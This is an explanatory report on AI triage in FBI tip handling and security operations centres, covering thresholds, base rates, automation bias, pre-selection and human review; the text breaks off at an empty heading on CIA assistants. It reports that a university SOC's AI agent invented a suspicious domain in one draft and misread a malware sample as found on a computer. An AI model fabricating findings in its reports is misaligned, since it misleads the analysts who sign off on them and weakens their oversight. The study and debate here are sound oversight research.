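# AI triage and human authority in intelligence and other analytic workflows

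## How an AI triage workflow works and where decisions are made in it

AI triage is the use of software to sort incoming material by how soon, or whether, a person should look at it. Organisations adopt it when they receive more material than their staff can examine, such as security alerts, intelligence reports, passenger records, photographs, hotline calls or X-ray images. Usually the software sorts the material and people make every consequential decision, meaning one that seriously affects someone or is hard to reverse, such as an arrest, a strike or a published intelligence judgement. The person who examines what the software passes on is the reviewer, who may be an analyst, an officer, a call screener or a radiologist. A reviewer who decides against the software's recommendation overrides it. At least formally, people keep authority, which is the recognised power to make a decision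 together with responsibility for it.

People and software make many small decisions before an item reaches a reviewer's screen. Someone defines what the machine's score measures, and someone sets the score below which nobody reads an item. A program selects which older records appear next to the new one and which sentences of a long report go into the summary. Few of these look like decisions to the people who make them, and for some it isn't obvious who is responsible.

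The standard way of dividing such work comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank published a scale of ten levels, from full human control to full autonomy. At one level the computer offers a complete set of options, and at another it narrows them down to a few. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) added a second dimension by splitting the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so a system can be almost fully automatic in analysis and fully manual in decision, as most AI triage roughly is.

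*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) objects that the ladder only covers situations where more automation must mean less human control, and that the four stages refine it while keeping full automation as the implied goal. One can still use the stages to describe a workflow without accepting that goal. A bigger difficulty for triage is that the stages classify steps by function, which does not always show where authority lies. Scoring belongs to the analysis stage, but if an item with a low score closes without anyone reading it, the score has in effect determined the outcome.

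According to *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), automating information acquisition and analysis can improve on unaided human performance even when the automation is right only 70% of the time, but automating decisions depends more on the person trusting the system to the right degree, because the person must either comply or refuse. An organisation may reasonably buy a mediocre scoring tool to aid analysis, and then use it to automate decisions by closing files that score low.

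### One tip, from arrival to closure

The FBI's tip line includes most of the steps in an AI triage workflow. The bureau told The Washington Times (2024) that it received an average of 4,300 calls and electronic tips a day. Suppose one is a call about a threat to a school.

The call first has to be turned into text. In the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026), FBI director Kash Patel wrote that AI tools now transcribe each call, draft a synopsis and compare it with other open complaints. (He also wrote that AI had no role at the bureau when he arrived, which does not fit the documents below, so his account needs some caution.) Even this step involves a choice about what to include in the synopsis. According to the 2023 inventory of AI uses from the Department of Justice, the FBI's parent department, the scoring model works from the synopsis of a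 call or the text of an electronic tip, so details left out of the synopsis cannot affect the score. If one model now drafts the synopsis and another scores it, only the person who took the call is in a position to notice an omission.

The model then scores the tip by estimating the probability that it has "lead value". The department's examples of lead value are a referral to a partner agency, an entry in the FBI's threat-tracking system, and a threat to life. The model was trained on how earlier reviewers handled complaints in the same system, so it estimates what a reviewer would have done with the tip, which is closely related to whether the threat is real but not the same. If reviewers used to dismiss a certain kind of true warning, the model will tend to score that kind low.

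Another decision is where to set the threshold, the score above which the machine passes an item to a person. The department says that social media posts directed to the FBI are too numerous to read, so only those above a threshold go forward for review. Whoever sets that number decides whose warnings go unread, though the choice can easily pass for a technical setting. One public trace of it is a September 2019 email among the records behind FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips*. In the email, a supervisory IT specialist at the FBI discussed algorithms from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. The specialist pointed to two tips in a very small sample that "would have been closed in the new workflow" and warned colleagues not to expect the algorithm to catch everything.

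Correlation links records that seem to concern the same person, place or event, and it can change how serious a tip looks. Our school call may be vague by itself but alarming beside a complaint from last month about the same boy. A wrong link puts suspicion on the wrong boy, while a missed link means that two related tips are each judged weak. Reviewers can check a link the machine has made by opening both records, but they have little way to find the links it missed. The Justice Department's inventory also lists CopLink X, which searches for associations across roughly a billion documents from around 2,000 state and local agencies, far too many for anyone to search by hand for missed links.

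Prioritisation means ranking the items that passed triage so that reviewers spend their limited time on the top of the list. Another version of the Department of Justice's inventory describes a queue with the highest-scoring tips first. If staff clear the queue every day, a low rank only delays an item's review by some hours, but if they never reach the bottom, the items there are in effect discarded without anyone having decided to discard them.

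The reviewer now reads the tip or, more likely, its summary. What they can do with it depends on its verifiability, meaning how easily they can check a machine's claim without redoing the work. A reviewer can check a summary in seconds if it links each statement to the passage of the recording behind it. To check a bare lead value of 0.31, they have to assess the tip afresh. The reviewer then judges whether the tip is credible and whether it is urgent, which is the step that everyone recognises as a decision. The machine's part in this step also varies. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) separates systems that only present an analysis from systems that also recommend an action and leave the final selection to the human. For example, an FBI examiner might see only a transcript, or a transcript with a proposed disposition.

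The next step is action, such as calling the local police, making a referral, or opening a new investigation. Software can also take this step, as when a security system disconnects a computer from the network as soon as an alert fires. By contrast, the Justice Department states that a human reviews all results from a separate FBI tool that finds objects in images and video, and that no action follows automatically from the algorithm alone.

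Closing an item without action is the decision that organisations describe least clearly. The unreviewed remainder consists of items that the machine ranks so low that no person sees them. FBI officials have said publicly that a human assesses every tip, which is compatible with the threshold for social media posts only if posts below it do not count as tips. The 2019 email is harder to interpret. Its author expected the algorithm to save "multiple reviews on junk tips", so a low score may have removed a second reading and left the first in place.

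A person can also assess a tip before the model does. Cynthia Kaiser, then deputy assistant director of the FBI's cyber division, described a process in which a person assesses the tip first and a language model then checks the synopsis for anything the person missed (The Washington Times, 2024). This order prevents a machine error from keeping a tip from human review, but people must still read everything, which is the work triage is meant to reduce.

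Outsiders cannot tell how well any of this works. The FBI declined to answer FedScoop's questions about the scoring, and it released the documents with redactions in the section on "scores". The bureau's chief AI officer counts 139 approved AI uses, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). In January 2026, the FBI had disclosed nine deployed uses as "high-impact", and it had not then completed the required risk-management steps for any of them.

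### Why most flags are wrong

Some results of an AI triage workflow follow from arithmetic, whatever the quality of the software. Suppose an organisation receives 10,000 items a day, and 10 of them are real, meaning they are what it is looking for. The base rate, the share of incoming items that are real, is 0.1%. The software flags 95% of the real items and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

- Real items flagged: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
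- Harmless items flagged (false positives): 0.02 × 9,990 = 199.8
- All flags: about 209, of which 9.5, or about 4.5%, are real

At ten minutes each, the flags take about 35 hours to review, a day's work for five people. Reading all 10,000 items would take nearly 1,700 hours. Even with this reduction, reviewers find that 21 of every 22 flags are harmless.

Perfect detection would raise the share of real items among the flags only from 4.5% to 4.8%. With the original detection rate, wrongly flagging just 0.1% of harmless items would raise it to 49%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) shows the same effect in computer security. Its example is a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching about ten records. Even a detector that never misses needs a false-positive rate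 of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, about 2% are real. Axelsson believed that staff who received so many false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm, even on days when they had time to investigate them all, but he had no measurements of staff behaviour. His intrusion figures were also assumptions, though the algebra does not depend on them.

Because real items are rare, a machine can also seem to miss very few of them when it misses many. A false negative is a real item that the machine does not flag, or that a reviewer sees and dismisses. In the example, the machine misses half a real item a day, roughly 180 a year, among some 9,790 unflagged items a day. An organisation can truthfully report that more than 99.99% of the items it closed without human review were harmless, but with a machine that caught nothing at all it could still report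 99.9%. Such a percentage is almost no help in judging how many real items get through. Finding that out takes another check, such as reading a random sample of the unflagged items.

Lowering the threshold catches more real items and flags more harmless ones, so the choice of threshold sets a price on a miss. Detection theory makes the price explicit. Suppose that the scores of harmless and of real items follow two bell curves of equal width σ, with averages μ₀ and μ₁. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is then

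τ* = (μ₀ + μ₁)/2 + σ²/(μ₁ − μ₀) × ln η, where η = (cost of a false positive × share of harmless items) / (cost of a miss × share of real items).

Under this formula, the example's rates are optimal if a miss is about 470 times as bad as a false positive. If a false positive only takes up ten minutes of reading, whoever chose the threshold has treated a missed item as equivalent to losing about 78 hours of a reviewer's time. That is far too low for a threat to a school, but may be too high for a duplicate invoice. Someone who picks a threshold off a chart can make this judgement without noticing.

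### What a second look adds

If a reviewer must confirm each flag before anyone acts on it, and the machine and reviewer err independently, their detection rates multiply, and so do their false-positive rates. For example, suppose the machine flags 95% of real items and 2% of harmless ones, and the reviewer confirms 90% of the real items flagged and 5% of the harmless ones. The joint detection rate is then 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, and the joint false-positive rate is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1%.

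| Who decides on the 209 flags | Real items acted on per day | Harmless items acted on per day | Share of actions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: every flag leads to action | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% |
| Reviewer whose errors are independent of the machine's | 8.6 | 10 | 46% |
| Reviewer who confirms 95% of real flags and half of the false ones | 9.0 | 100 | 8% |

In the middle row, independent review prevents 190 wrongful actions a day and loses about one real item. This is the simplest argument for human review, and it depends on the review being independent.

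Two common features of these workflows violate that assumption. First, if the reviewer reads the same synopsis that the model scored, a misleading synopsis misleads both. A harmless tip flagged because it sounds menacing will sound menacing to the reviewer too. The FBI's model also learned from earlier reviewers' decisions and has presumably absorbed some of their habits. Second, reviewers who see a high score before reading the tip start from that score, so their judgment is at best a partial second opinion. In both situations, the chance that the reviewer wrongly confirms a flagged item is higher than the 5% that a test on unsorted items would show. The bottom row of the table uses invented rates to show how quickly the benefit of review shrinks. A reviewer who confirms everything produces the same results as the top row, and the organisation still pays for the review.

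Dependence between the AI and the human reviewer also has an apparent benefit. When both recognise the same obvious cases, the reviewer rejects fewer of the real items the AI flags, so the joint detection rate is higher than the product of their separate rates. The real items still missed are then the ones that neither would recognise.

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, September 2026) applies the same multiplication to a simulated security team that can check only some of its alerts. Three detectors, on the network, individual computers and industrial control equipment, together flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. The simulated analyst has the 90% and 5% rates used above. When analysts review 12% of the alerts, the final detection rate is 97.1% and the final false-alarm rate is 12.6%. When they review all the alerts, the false-alarm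 rate falls to 0.7%, but the detection rate also falls, to 88.5%. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that full human review is not the best policy for detection.

The result comes from a model with illustrative inputs, not from measurements of a working security team. It also depends on the assumption, which Aljumaily and colleagues state openly, that the system acts automatically on every alert no analyst reviews. Reviewers in such a system can only cancel actions, so more review means fewer detections. If unreviewed alerts lapse instead, the same inputs give a detection rate of about 0.11 when analysts review 12% of alerts and 0.885 when they review all of them. An organisation therefore has to know what happens to unreviewed alerts before it can decide how many alerts people should review.

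Even if its assumptions are accepted, the simulation does not support the abstract's claim that the ideal amount of review lies somewhere between none and all. In its formulas, detection and false alarms both fall linearly as the share of alerts reviewed rises. If a missed attack, a false alarm and an analyst's time each have a fixed weight, the best share is therefore either none or all, depending on those weights. At the simulation's 2% base rate, going from 12% to full review prevents about 68 wrongful automatic actions for each additional attack it lets through. That trade may not be worthwhile if each action blocks one email, but it may be very worthwhile if each action shuts down a pump in a refinery. The simulation also assumes that the detectors err independently, that analysts never tire, and that they pick alerts at random, whereas a real team would start with the highest scores.

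### Automation bias and pre-selection

People often use one name for two different problems that can arise between machine and reviewer. Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than the visible evidence warrants, as when the reviewer accepts all 209 flags without scrutiny. Pre-selection is when the machine determines which options or items a person sees at all. The half item a day that is never flagged is lost to pre-selection, regardless of the reviewer's state of mind.

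In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes automation bias in military targeting from the "triage trap", his term for pre-selection under time pressure. In automation bias, he writes, a commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the system recommended it. In the triage trap, the system shows one target, and the commander approves it rather than choosing among several. Talbert classifies the errors of Patriot missile crews in 2003 as automation bias. The crews had human observations that contradicted an automated threat classification, but they trusted the classification, which contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft.

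Talbert's example of the other failure comes from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. An AI system was searching a hotel's surveillance feeds for a role-player from the opposing team. The man left by a side exit with his head lowered and a simple disguise, and the system ranked that feed below more confident matches. An analyst later rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk, but only went back because another sensor had suggested that he was no longer in the building. This is one anecdote, and Talbert does not present it as proof. It does show that when people recover from pre-selection, they do so through information the machine has not filtered.

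Automation bias and pre-selection therefore need different remedies. Remedies for automation bias include teaching reviewers how often the machine is wrong, encouraging them to doubt it and giving them time to look. These do not help with pre-selection, because a reviewer cannot question an item that never appeared. Pre-selection has to be addressed by changing what the system must show. Talbert wants military doctrine to define where a system has to present competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this slows the process somewhat. He also proposes safeguards for the reviewer's side, such as hiding the confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement. These are still needed when the system shows more options, because a reviewer who approves whatever is on the screen will not do better with three targets if one of them carries the machine's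 recommendation.

The distinction between visible and hidden items is less clear in a long ranked list. A reviewer could scroll down to item 4,000, but none ever will. Talbert allows for this by referring to alternatives that are only nominally present. A fair test of whether an item was visible is whether the reviewer could have reached it in the time they had.

Pre-selection also moves authority without anyone reassigning it. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) set out five levels of autonomy for military AI. At the second level, the machine only ranks options and gives advice, and the human is still the "primary authority". Yet they say the choices are already narrowed at this level, before any deliberation starts. They also say that early AI tools for surveillance and reconnaissance have demonstrated the effect, but they name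 no deployment and give no data. The mechanism is still plausible, because it needs only a threshold and a reviewer who works from the list. In the example above, whoever moved the threshold so that the machine flagged 100 items a day instead of 209 would change which cases people decide, without changing any reviewer's formal powers.

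## Security alerts: an AI agent investigates, an analyst closes the ticket

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for signs of intrusion. Detection software on laptops, servers and firewalls raises an alert when activity matches a rule, and a central log platform, the SIEM (security information and event management), collects the alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys 87 core studies of how AI can help with these alerts. It describes a division of labour in which tier 1 analysts do the initial triage, tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and tier 3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for threats.

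Nearly all alerts are harmless. Ndichu and colleagues cite one large centre where only about one alert in 10,000 had a link to a true attack, ten times rarer than in the worked example above. They define alert fatigue by three quantities, and it sets in when any of them exceeds what the centre tolerates:

- Uninvestigated rate: alerts on which no analyst reaches a decision, divided by all alerts
- False-positive rate: harmless alerts that analysts call malicious, divided by all harmless alerts
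- Loss of quality: analysts' accuracy at the start of a shift minus their accuracy some hours in

A centre can calculate its uninvestigated rate from its ticketing system, but to measure the false-positive rate and the loss of quality, it must review closed alerts to establish their true status. Taken literally, the definition of the uninvestigated rate also includes alerts that software closes by itself, however good the software is. Automating closure may therefore reduce analysts' workload while raising the centre's uninvestigated rate.

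### How alerts become incidents

One attack usually sets off several alerts. Suppose an employee types her password into a fake login page. The mail filter flags the email that linked to it, the identity system flags a login from a new country, and the mail server flags a new rule that forwards her invoices to an outside address. Each of these events can be harmless on its own. Correlation software groups the alerts because they involve the same account within a few hours, so the analyst receives one incident in which the events make sense together. Simple methods match alerts that share an account, machine or address. More complex ones trace which program started another, or learn which events tend to occur in sequence.

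Grouping alerts into incidents saves a lot of reading, but each human decision then affects more alerts, because closing an incident closes every alert in it. If the software has put a real intruder's login in an incident about a misconfigured printer, an analyst who closes the incident also dismisses the login. The analyst could read the individual alerts first, but has little reason to when the incident as a whole looks routine.

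Grouping also depends on which alerts earlier steps let through. Ndichu and colleagues divide alert screening into four stages: filtering out probable false alarms, ranking the rest, grouping them, and using language models to explain and summarise. A filter that judges alerts one at a time will tend to drop weak alerts, which only mean something in a group. It is hard to say how often this happens in working centres. Ndichu and colleagues count 30 studies of grouping and attack reconstruction, and nearly all the representative ones rely on public benchmarks or simulations.

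### The agent at a university centre

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in the SOC of a large university, where two doctoral students took jobs as tier 1 analysts and worked regular shifts. Most of their colleagues were also students, working 10 to 20 hours a week. The two noticed that analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab, pasting them into another and waiting, and only a small fraction of it judging whether alerts were real intrusions. The researchers built an AI agent, called the Companion, to do the copying and waiting.

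A real ticket from July 2026 shows what the job involves. A computer inside the university had contacted a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a machine on a private network reachable from outside. The tunnel's default web name includes four common words joined by hyphens, and a detection rule fires on that pattern. Students use such tunnels for their own projects, and at least one known group of attackers uses them to control infected machines. With a ticket like this, the work goes roughly as follows:

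1. The analyst enters the ticket number, and the agent retrieves the ticket.
2. The agent looks up the outside address in several threat-intelligence services.
3. It searches the SIEM for the internal network address that contacted the outside one at that time.
4. Because network addresses pass from device to device, it looks up which device held that one at that moment.
5. It finds the device's registered owner.
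6. It drafts a report in the centre's own format, with an assessment, the evidence and a recommended action.
7. The analyst reads the draft, asks for more work or starts again if necessary, then files a report and closes the ticket.

A language model chooses each step based on the last result, so the order can vary. It can call only a fixed set of read-only functions that the researchers configured in advance, and the software checks the format of every request. The agent cannot close a ticket, disable an account or change a setting, so Banstola and colleagues say that a failed run only wastes an investigation. This is true of the tools' direct effects, but if an analyst files a wrong draft, an intruder may stay in the network. The models run on a machine inside the SOC, so the names of students and devices don't leave the university.

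Formal authority rests with the analyst, who signs the report and answers for it. Pre-selection is harder to locate. The agent works only on tickets that pass the detection rules, and within each ticket it shows only the results of the searches it ran. The interface keeps every query and raw response, so an analyst can trace a statement to its source, but it takes someone who knows the procedure to notice that the agent left out a search it should have run. On four tickets, analysts told the agent that it had skipped a step, such as checking Microsoft Defender.

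Analysts could also write the agent's standing instructions, which set the order of the searches, the layout of the report and when to abandon a line of inquiry. This gives them some control over what the agent leaves out. But if an analyst tends to drop a certain kind of inquiry too early, the instructions can lead the agent to do the same.

### What the analysts kept and what they struck out

The other analysts had access to the agent for the last four months. Use was voluntary, and the SOC's managers admitted only experienced analysts, to reduce the risk that someone would overlook an error. Six analysts ran 108 tickets through it, and three of those analysts handled 100 of the tickets. The two embedded researchers then compared each draft with the report the analyst filed.

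Analysts reused some or all of the draft's text on 98 tickets (91%). They kept its verdict on 72 (67%) and its recommended action on 74 (69%). They tended either to keep almost all of a draft or to write most of the report themselves. When they removed the recommended action, they usually deleted the last few sentences and kept the investigation before them.

The 69% overstates how often analysts accepted the agent's recommended actions, because it includes all 38 tickets on which the draft called the alert harmless and there was no action to strike out. On the other 70 tickets, analysts kept the recommendation 36 times and struck it out 34 times, twice only because the action had already happened. They never added an action that the agent had not proposed.

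The published counts also show how verdicts changed between the draft and the closed ticket:

| Verdict in the agent's draft | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Of the 36 changes, 34 made the verdict milder. Banstola and colleagues examined the seven tickets changed from malicious to benign and count one as a clear error by the agent. A Windows computer had contacted a harmless service that tells users their own internet address. The alert linked to a malware sample as background because some password-stealing malware uses such services. In its draft, the agent treated the sample as if it had been found on the computer, even though it also reported no matching activity there. The other six tickets were judgment calls. Five depended on how much a clean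 reputation for an outside address should count against a malicious-looking signature, and in four of those the firewall had already blocked the traffic.

Of the 26 tickets that analysts changed from uncertain to benign, 15 were tunnel alerts like the one described above. Analysts also deleted the draft's stated uncertainty on 26 tickets, presumably the same ones. Banstola and colleagues attribute the tunnel changes to local knowledge. Tunnels are ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices, and no database the agent could search contained that fact.

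This is a good example of what a person can add, but it leaves some doubt about each of the 15 alerts. Most tunnels on campus belong to students, so any particular one is probably harmless, but a tunnel would also be good cover for an attacker. Even if an analyst was right to close every ticket, deleting the uncertainty may have been a mistake. A colleague who later comes across the same computer in another incident will find a ticket marked benign, with no sign that the verdict was based on what students usually do.

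### What a screenshot proves

Analysts hardly used the agent in its first weeks. Its drafts gave the result of each lookup as text, and analysts would not rely on the text even though it was correct. One insisted on repeating every lookup by hand, which defeated the purpose of the agent. The researchers then added a browser that opens the page behind each lookup and takes a screenshot, and tickets began to include these screenshots on 28 May 2026. Analysts used the agent on three tickets in the four weeks before that date, and on 47.9% of the centre's tickets in the last four weeks on record. They kept at least some of the screenshots on 95 of the 105 tickets that followed the change.

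Banstola and colleagues conclude that adoption depended on whether analysts could verify the agent's findings. A language model can make up what a threat-intelligence service returned, and the analyst cannot tell without repeating the lookup. The model they used produces only text, so it could not have invented the image of the service's own page, which an analyst can view in seconds.

The rise may also have occurred because the change saved analysts a chore, since they had always attached such screenshots to their own reports. The study cannot separate the two effects, and a comparison with three earlier tickets is weak evidence. Keeping a screenshot also doesn't show that the analyst examined it.

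A screenshot also can't establish that a lookup was relevant. It shows only that the lookup took place and what it returned. In the case of the misread malware sample, the agent did look the sample up, so a screenshot of that page would have been genuine, but the page had nothing to do with the computer under investigation.

The researchers recorded one fabrication, which got past this safeguard. On a tunnel alert, the draft named a suspicious tunnel domain that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The domain had the right pattern and looked like every other finding in the draft. The analyst discovered the problem only by asking where the domain had come from, but on 91 of the 108 tickets, analysts sent no message after the opening request. The researchers had the raw search results as well as the drafts, so they could have found fabrications that analysts overlooked, but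 they report no others.

The agent probably saves time, but the baseline is too weak to say how much. The three main users closed tickets at medians of 9.9, 7.6 and 20.6 minutes after loading them. Before the deployment, their estimates for working a ticket by hand were 10 to 20 minutes, about 15 minutes for a usual ticket, and 8 minutes for a routine ticket or 20 to 30 for a complex one. Banstola and colleagues put the saving at 30–50%, based mostly on what the analysts said afterwards. Nobody timed manual work, and the analysts chose which tickets to give to the agent. But the recorded times include interruptions, which make the agent look slower than it was. They also don't separate the agent's running time from the analyst's reading time, so how long anyone spent checking a draft is unknown.

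### Did the analysts trust it too much?

Banstola and colleagues write that their observations seem to ease the worry that analysts will accept AI output without checking it. Analysts were suspicious until they had screenshots, they changed verdicts they disagreed with, and they caught some mistakes. This shows that they did not blindly accept everything, but it provides little evidence about missed attacks because nobody independently checked the verdicts.

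The gap matters most for the 38 drafts that called an alert harmless. Analysts agreed with all of them, as good reviewers would if every draft was right, but the records would look the same if two were wrong and the analysts missed it. Including tickets whose drafts gave other verdicts, analysts closed 71 as benign. Banstola and colleagues suggest hiring independent analysts to redo some tickets. At 15 minutes each, redoing all 71 without seeing the drafts would take about 18 hours.

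A randomised trial at Microsoft suggests what such a check might find. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 professional analysts judge emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 56 saw an AI agent's verdict and reasoning for each email, and a control group of 52 saw neither. The rest worked through a queue without knowing that the agent had sorted it. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some by reversing its verdict and attaching a plausible justification. He told the analysts who saw the verdicts that the agent was 80% accurate for "malicious" verdicts and 95% accurate for "not malicious" ones.

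| The agent's verdict | Same verdict from analysts who saw it | Same verdict from the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, planted error | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, planted error | 46% | 17% |

Seeing a "malicious" verdict made no statistically significant difference to the analysts' judgment, but seeing a "harmless" one made them much more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. The university's records fit this pattern, since analysts there overruled drafts that recommended action but never one that recommended no action.

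If the 46% rate also held at the university, one wrong "harmless" draft would have had a 46% chance of getting past its analyst, and three would have had about a 10% chance of all getting past. Agreement on all 38 tickets is therefore some evidence that the agent made few such errors, though it is also consistent with one or two missed attacks. This is only a rough guide, because judging emails is a different task from judging network alerts, and the planted justifications may have been more or less convincing than real mistakes.

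The Microsoft product closes emails that it judges harmless without showing them to anyone. Bono instead argues that the trial supports this, since analysts mostly agree with the agent anyway. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and more than four fifths of the gain came from not reading the emails it had cleared. But the control group, who hadn't seen the agent's verdicts, caught 83% of the malicious emails that it had wrongly cleared. Bono's main test of an imperfect agent assumes that it recognises 80% of malicious emails, which he describes as close to Microsoft's internal measurements. At that rate the agent closes one malicious email in five unread, and analysts then confirm 88% of the rest, for a final detection rate of about 70%. The control group detected 79%, although the difference was not statistically significant.

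Trust may also grow with time. The university's agent was an unofficial tool that analysts used at their own risk, and Banstola and colleagues expect that this made them careful. Towards the end, one of the main users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Analysts reused more of a draft when they had written the agent's instructions themselves, with a median text similarity of 98.2%, against 69.8% under the original default instructions. Banstola and colleagues associate this with analysts becoming more comfortable trusting the agent. Analysts may also just prefer reports in the form they asked for. Under either explanation, the higher reuse doesn't show that the drafts were more accurate.

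### Questions to a chatbot

A larger study, *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), is similarly reassuring. It found that analysts used GPT-4 to make sense of evidence and kept the important decisions for themselves. The study analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to the model between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% concerned computer commands, typically what a given command does, while 22% asked for help with writing and 11% concerned code. Most multi-step conversations ended after two or three queries. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, likewise reports in its *AI cybersecurity study* that analysts preferred to get evidence and context for making their own decisions.

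The set-up partly accounts for this result. The model had no access to the company's security systems, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so it had little basis for judging whether an alert was a real attack. The queries also don't show what analysts did with the answers. If an analyst asks what an unfamiliar command does, reads that it is a routine update and closes the alert, the analyst has made the decision, but the model's answer determined it. Singh and colleagues did not assess whether the answers were correct.

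Still, the preference for evidence over verdicts appears in both places, and practitioners elsewhere express it. Most of the 25 practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) valued language models for reporting and summaries, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that gives no verdict. It suggests which evidence to look at and presents the evidence for and against each explanation. It improved the accuracy of 13 people by 21.1%, but none of them were security analysts.

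### How sure is sure enough to close a ticket?

An "uncertain" verdict leaves the analyst to decide how much doubt is acceptable, and this depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose building those costs into the display. Let p be the probability that an alert is malicious. Closing it has an expected cost of p × (cost of a miss), and escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Escalating is at least as good whenever

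p ≥ (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating an alert is 1/11, or about 9%. A reader who sees "9% likely to be malicious" will probably take it as a reason to close the alert, even though it is high enough to escalate. A display that shows the recommended action beside the percentage could prevent that misreading. The display only works if the percentage is calibrated, so that about nine in every hundred alerts marked 9% are malicious.

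Chowdhury and Tanvir tested their alert display on a standard set of network data, using threshold rules in place of analysts. The rule for an ordinary display escalated every alert above 50%, and the rule for their display escalated every alert above 9%. With one of their two detection models, the lower threshold cut missed attacks from 27,400 to 77 and raised false alarms from 12,034 to 18,007. A safety rule that also escalates alerts between 45% and 55% has no effect, because the 9% threshold already covers them. The test does not show whether people would follow the display, and a study with 40 participants is planned but has not been run.

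If a missed intrusion is ten times as bad as an unnecessary investigation, closing the tunnel alerts was right under the cost formula as long as fewer than one in eleven such campus tunnels is malicious, which seems very likely. If it is a thousand times as bad, the limit is about one in a thousand, and an analyst's general sense of what students do may not be precise enough to tell whether the true rate is below that.

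### When a person is too slow

Some people in the industry think this attention to human review misses the bigger problem of speed. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that defenders are limited to human speed as long as a person makes the decision, while attackers can move at machine speed. It cites an industry tracker in which the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack using it fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. In TechRadar's *Security at machine speed*, the chief executive of the security firm Mitiga describes live demonstrations at a 2026 conference in which AI-driven attacks went from first access to full control of a network in under a minute.

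The tracker's figures bear on how fast organisations must repair their software, not on how they handle alerts. The demonstrations do concern alerts, but they come from a stage presentation and from someone who sells security services. Even so, at a centre with a backlog, an attack that did its damage in an hour would be over before anyone opened the ticket, and the university's median of 11.5 minutes per ticket would be far too slow to stop one that took a minute.

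The Cipher Brief also points out that there is little reason to use the machine if reviewers redo all its work, but little reason to have reviewers if they don't. Good documentation partly solves this problem when reviewers have time to check, because checking a well-documented claim takes much less work than producing it.

The usual reply is to let software take reversible steps and leave the rest to a person. Locking an account for 15 minutes stops an intruder who has stolen the password, and if the alarm was false, the owner loses 15 minutes of access. Wiping a computer permanently destroys work and evidence. The opinion piece itself recommends rules that distinguish reversible from irreversible actions and contained effects from wide ones. Products already work this way. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes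 an agent that contains threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself when its confidence is high. At the university, too, the firewall had blocked some of the traffic before the agent or the analyst looked at it.

People disagree about which actions need an analyst's approval. ITBusinessNet's *Why “Agentic AI” in the SOC Still Needs Human Oversight* (2026) includes suspending an account and cutting a computer off from the network, although both are technically easy to undo. In PCQuest's *Agentic AI in cybersecurity*, Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos says a person should be able to review, interrupt or redirect any automatic response that could affect essential systems or disrupt users.

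Part of the disagreement is about what "reversible" means. An administrator can reconnect a hospital's server in a second, but cannot undo the effects of an hour in which doctors could not see test results. The cost formula above also applies here if the cost of a miss is replaced with the damage an intruder could do while the alert waits for review. Wrongly locking a student's account does little harm, so a fairly low probability of an intrusion justifies an automatic lock. Even a high probability may not justify disconnecting the hospital's server. Someone must also be available to reverse the action. If nobody reads the list of locked accounts over a weekend, a lock meant to last 15 minutes lasts two days without anyone having decided that it should.

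Closing an alert automatically can be riskier than locking an account, even though an analyst can reopen the ticket at any time. An employee who is wrongly locked out will call the help desk within minutes, but nobody calls about an intrusion that the software has filed as harmless. Bugal recommends reviewing completed investigations, especially in the first 90 to 180 days after a team introduces automation. Where only one alert in 10,000 is real, a random sample of a few hundred closed alerts would probably contain no missed attacks, so a team would do better to include many closed alerts that were borderline cases.

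## Intelligence analysis: AI assistants at the CIA and other US agencies

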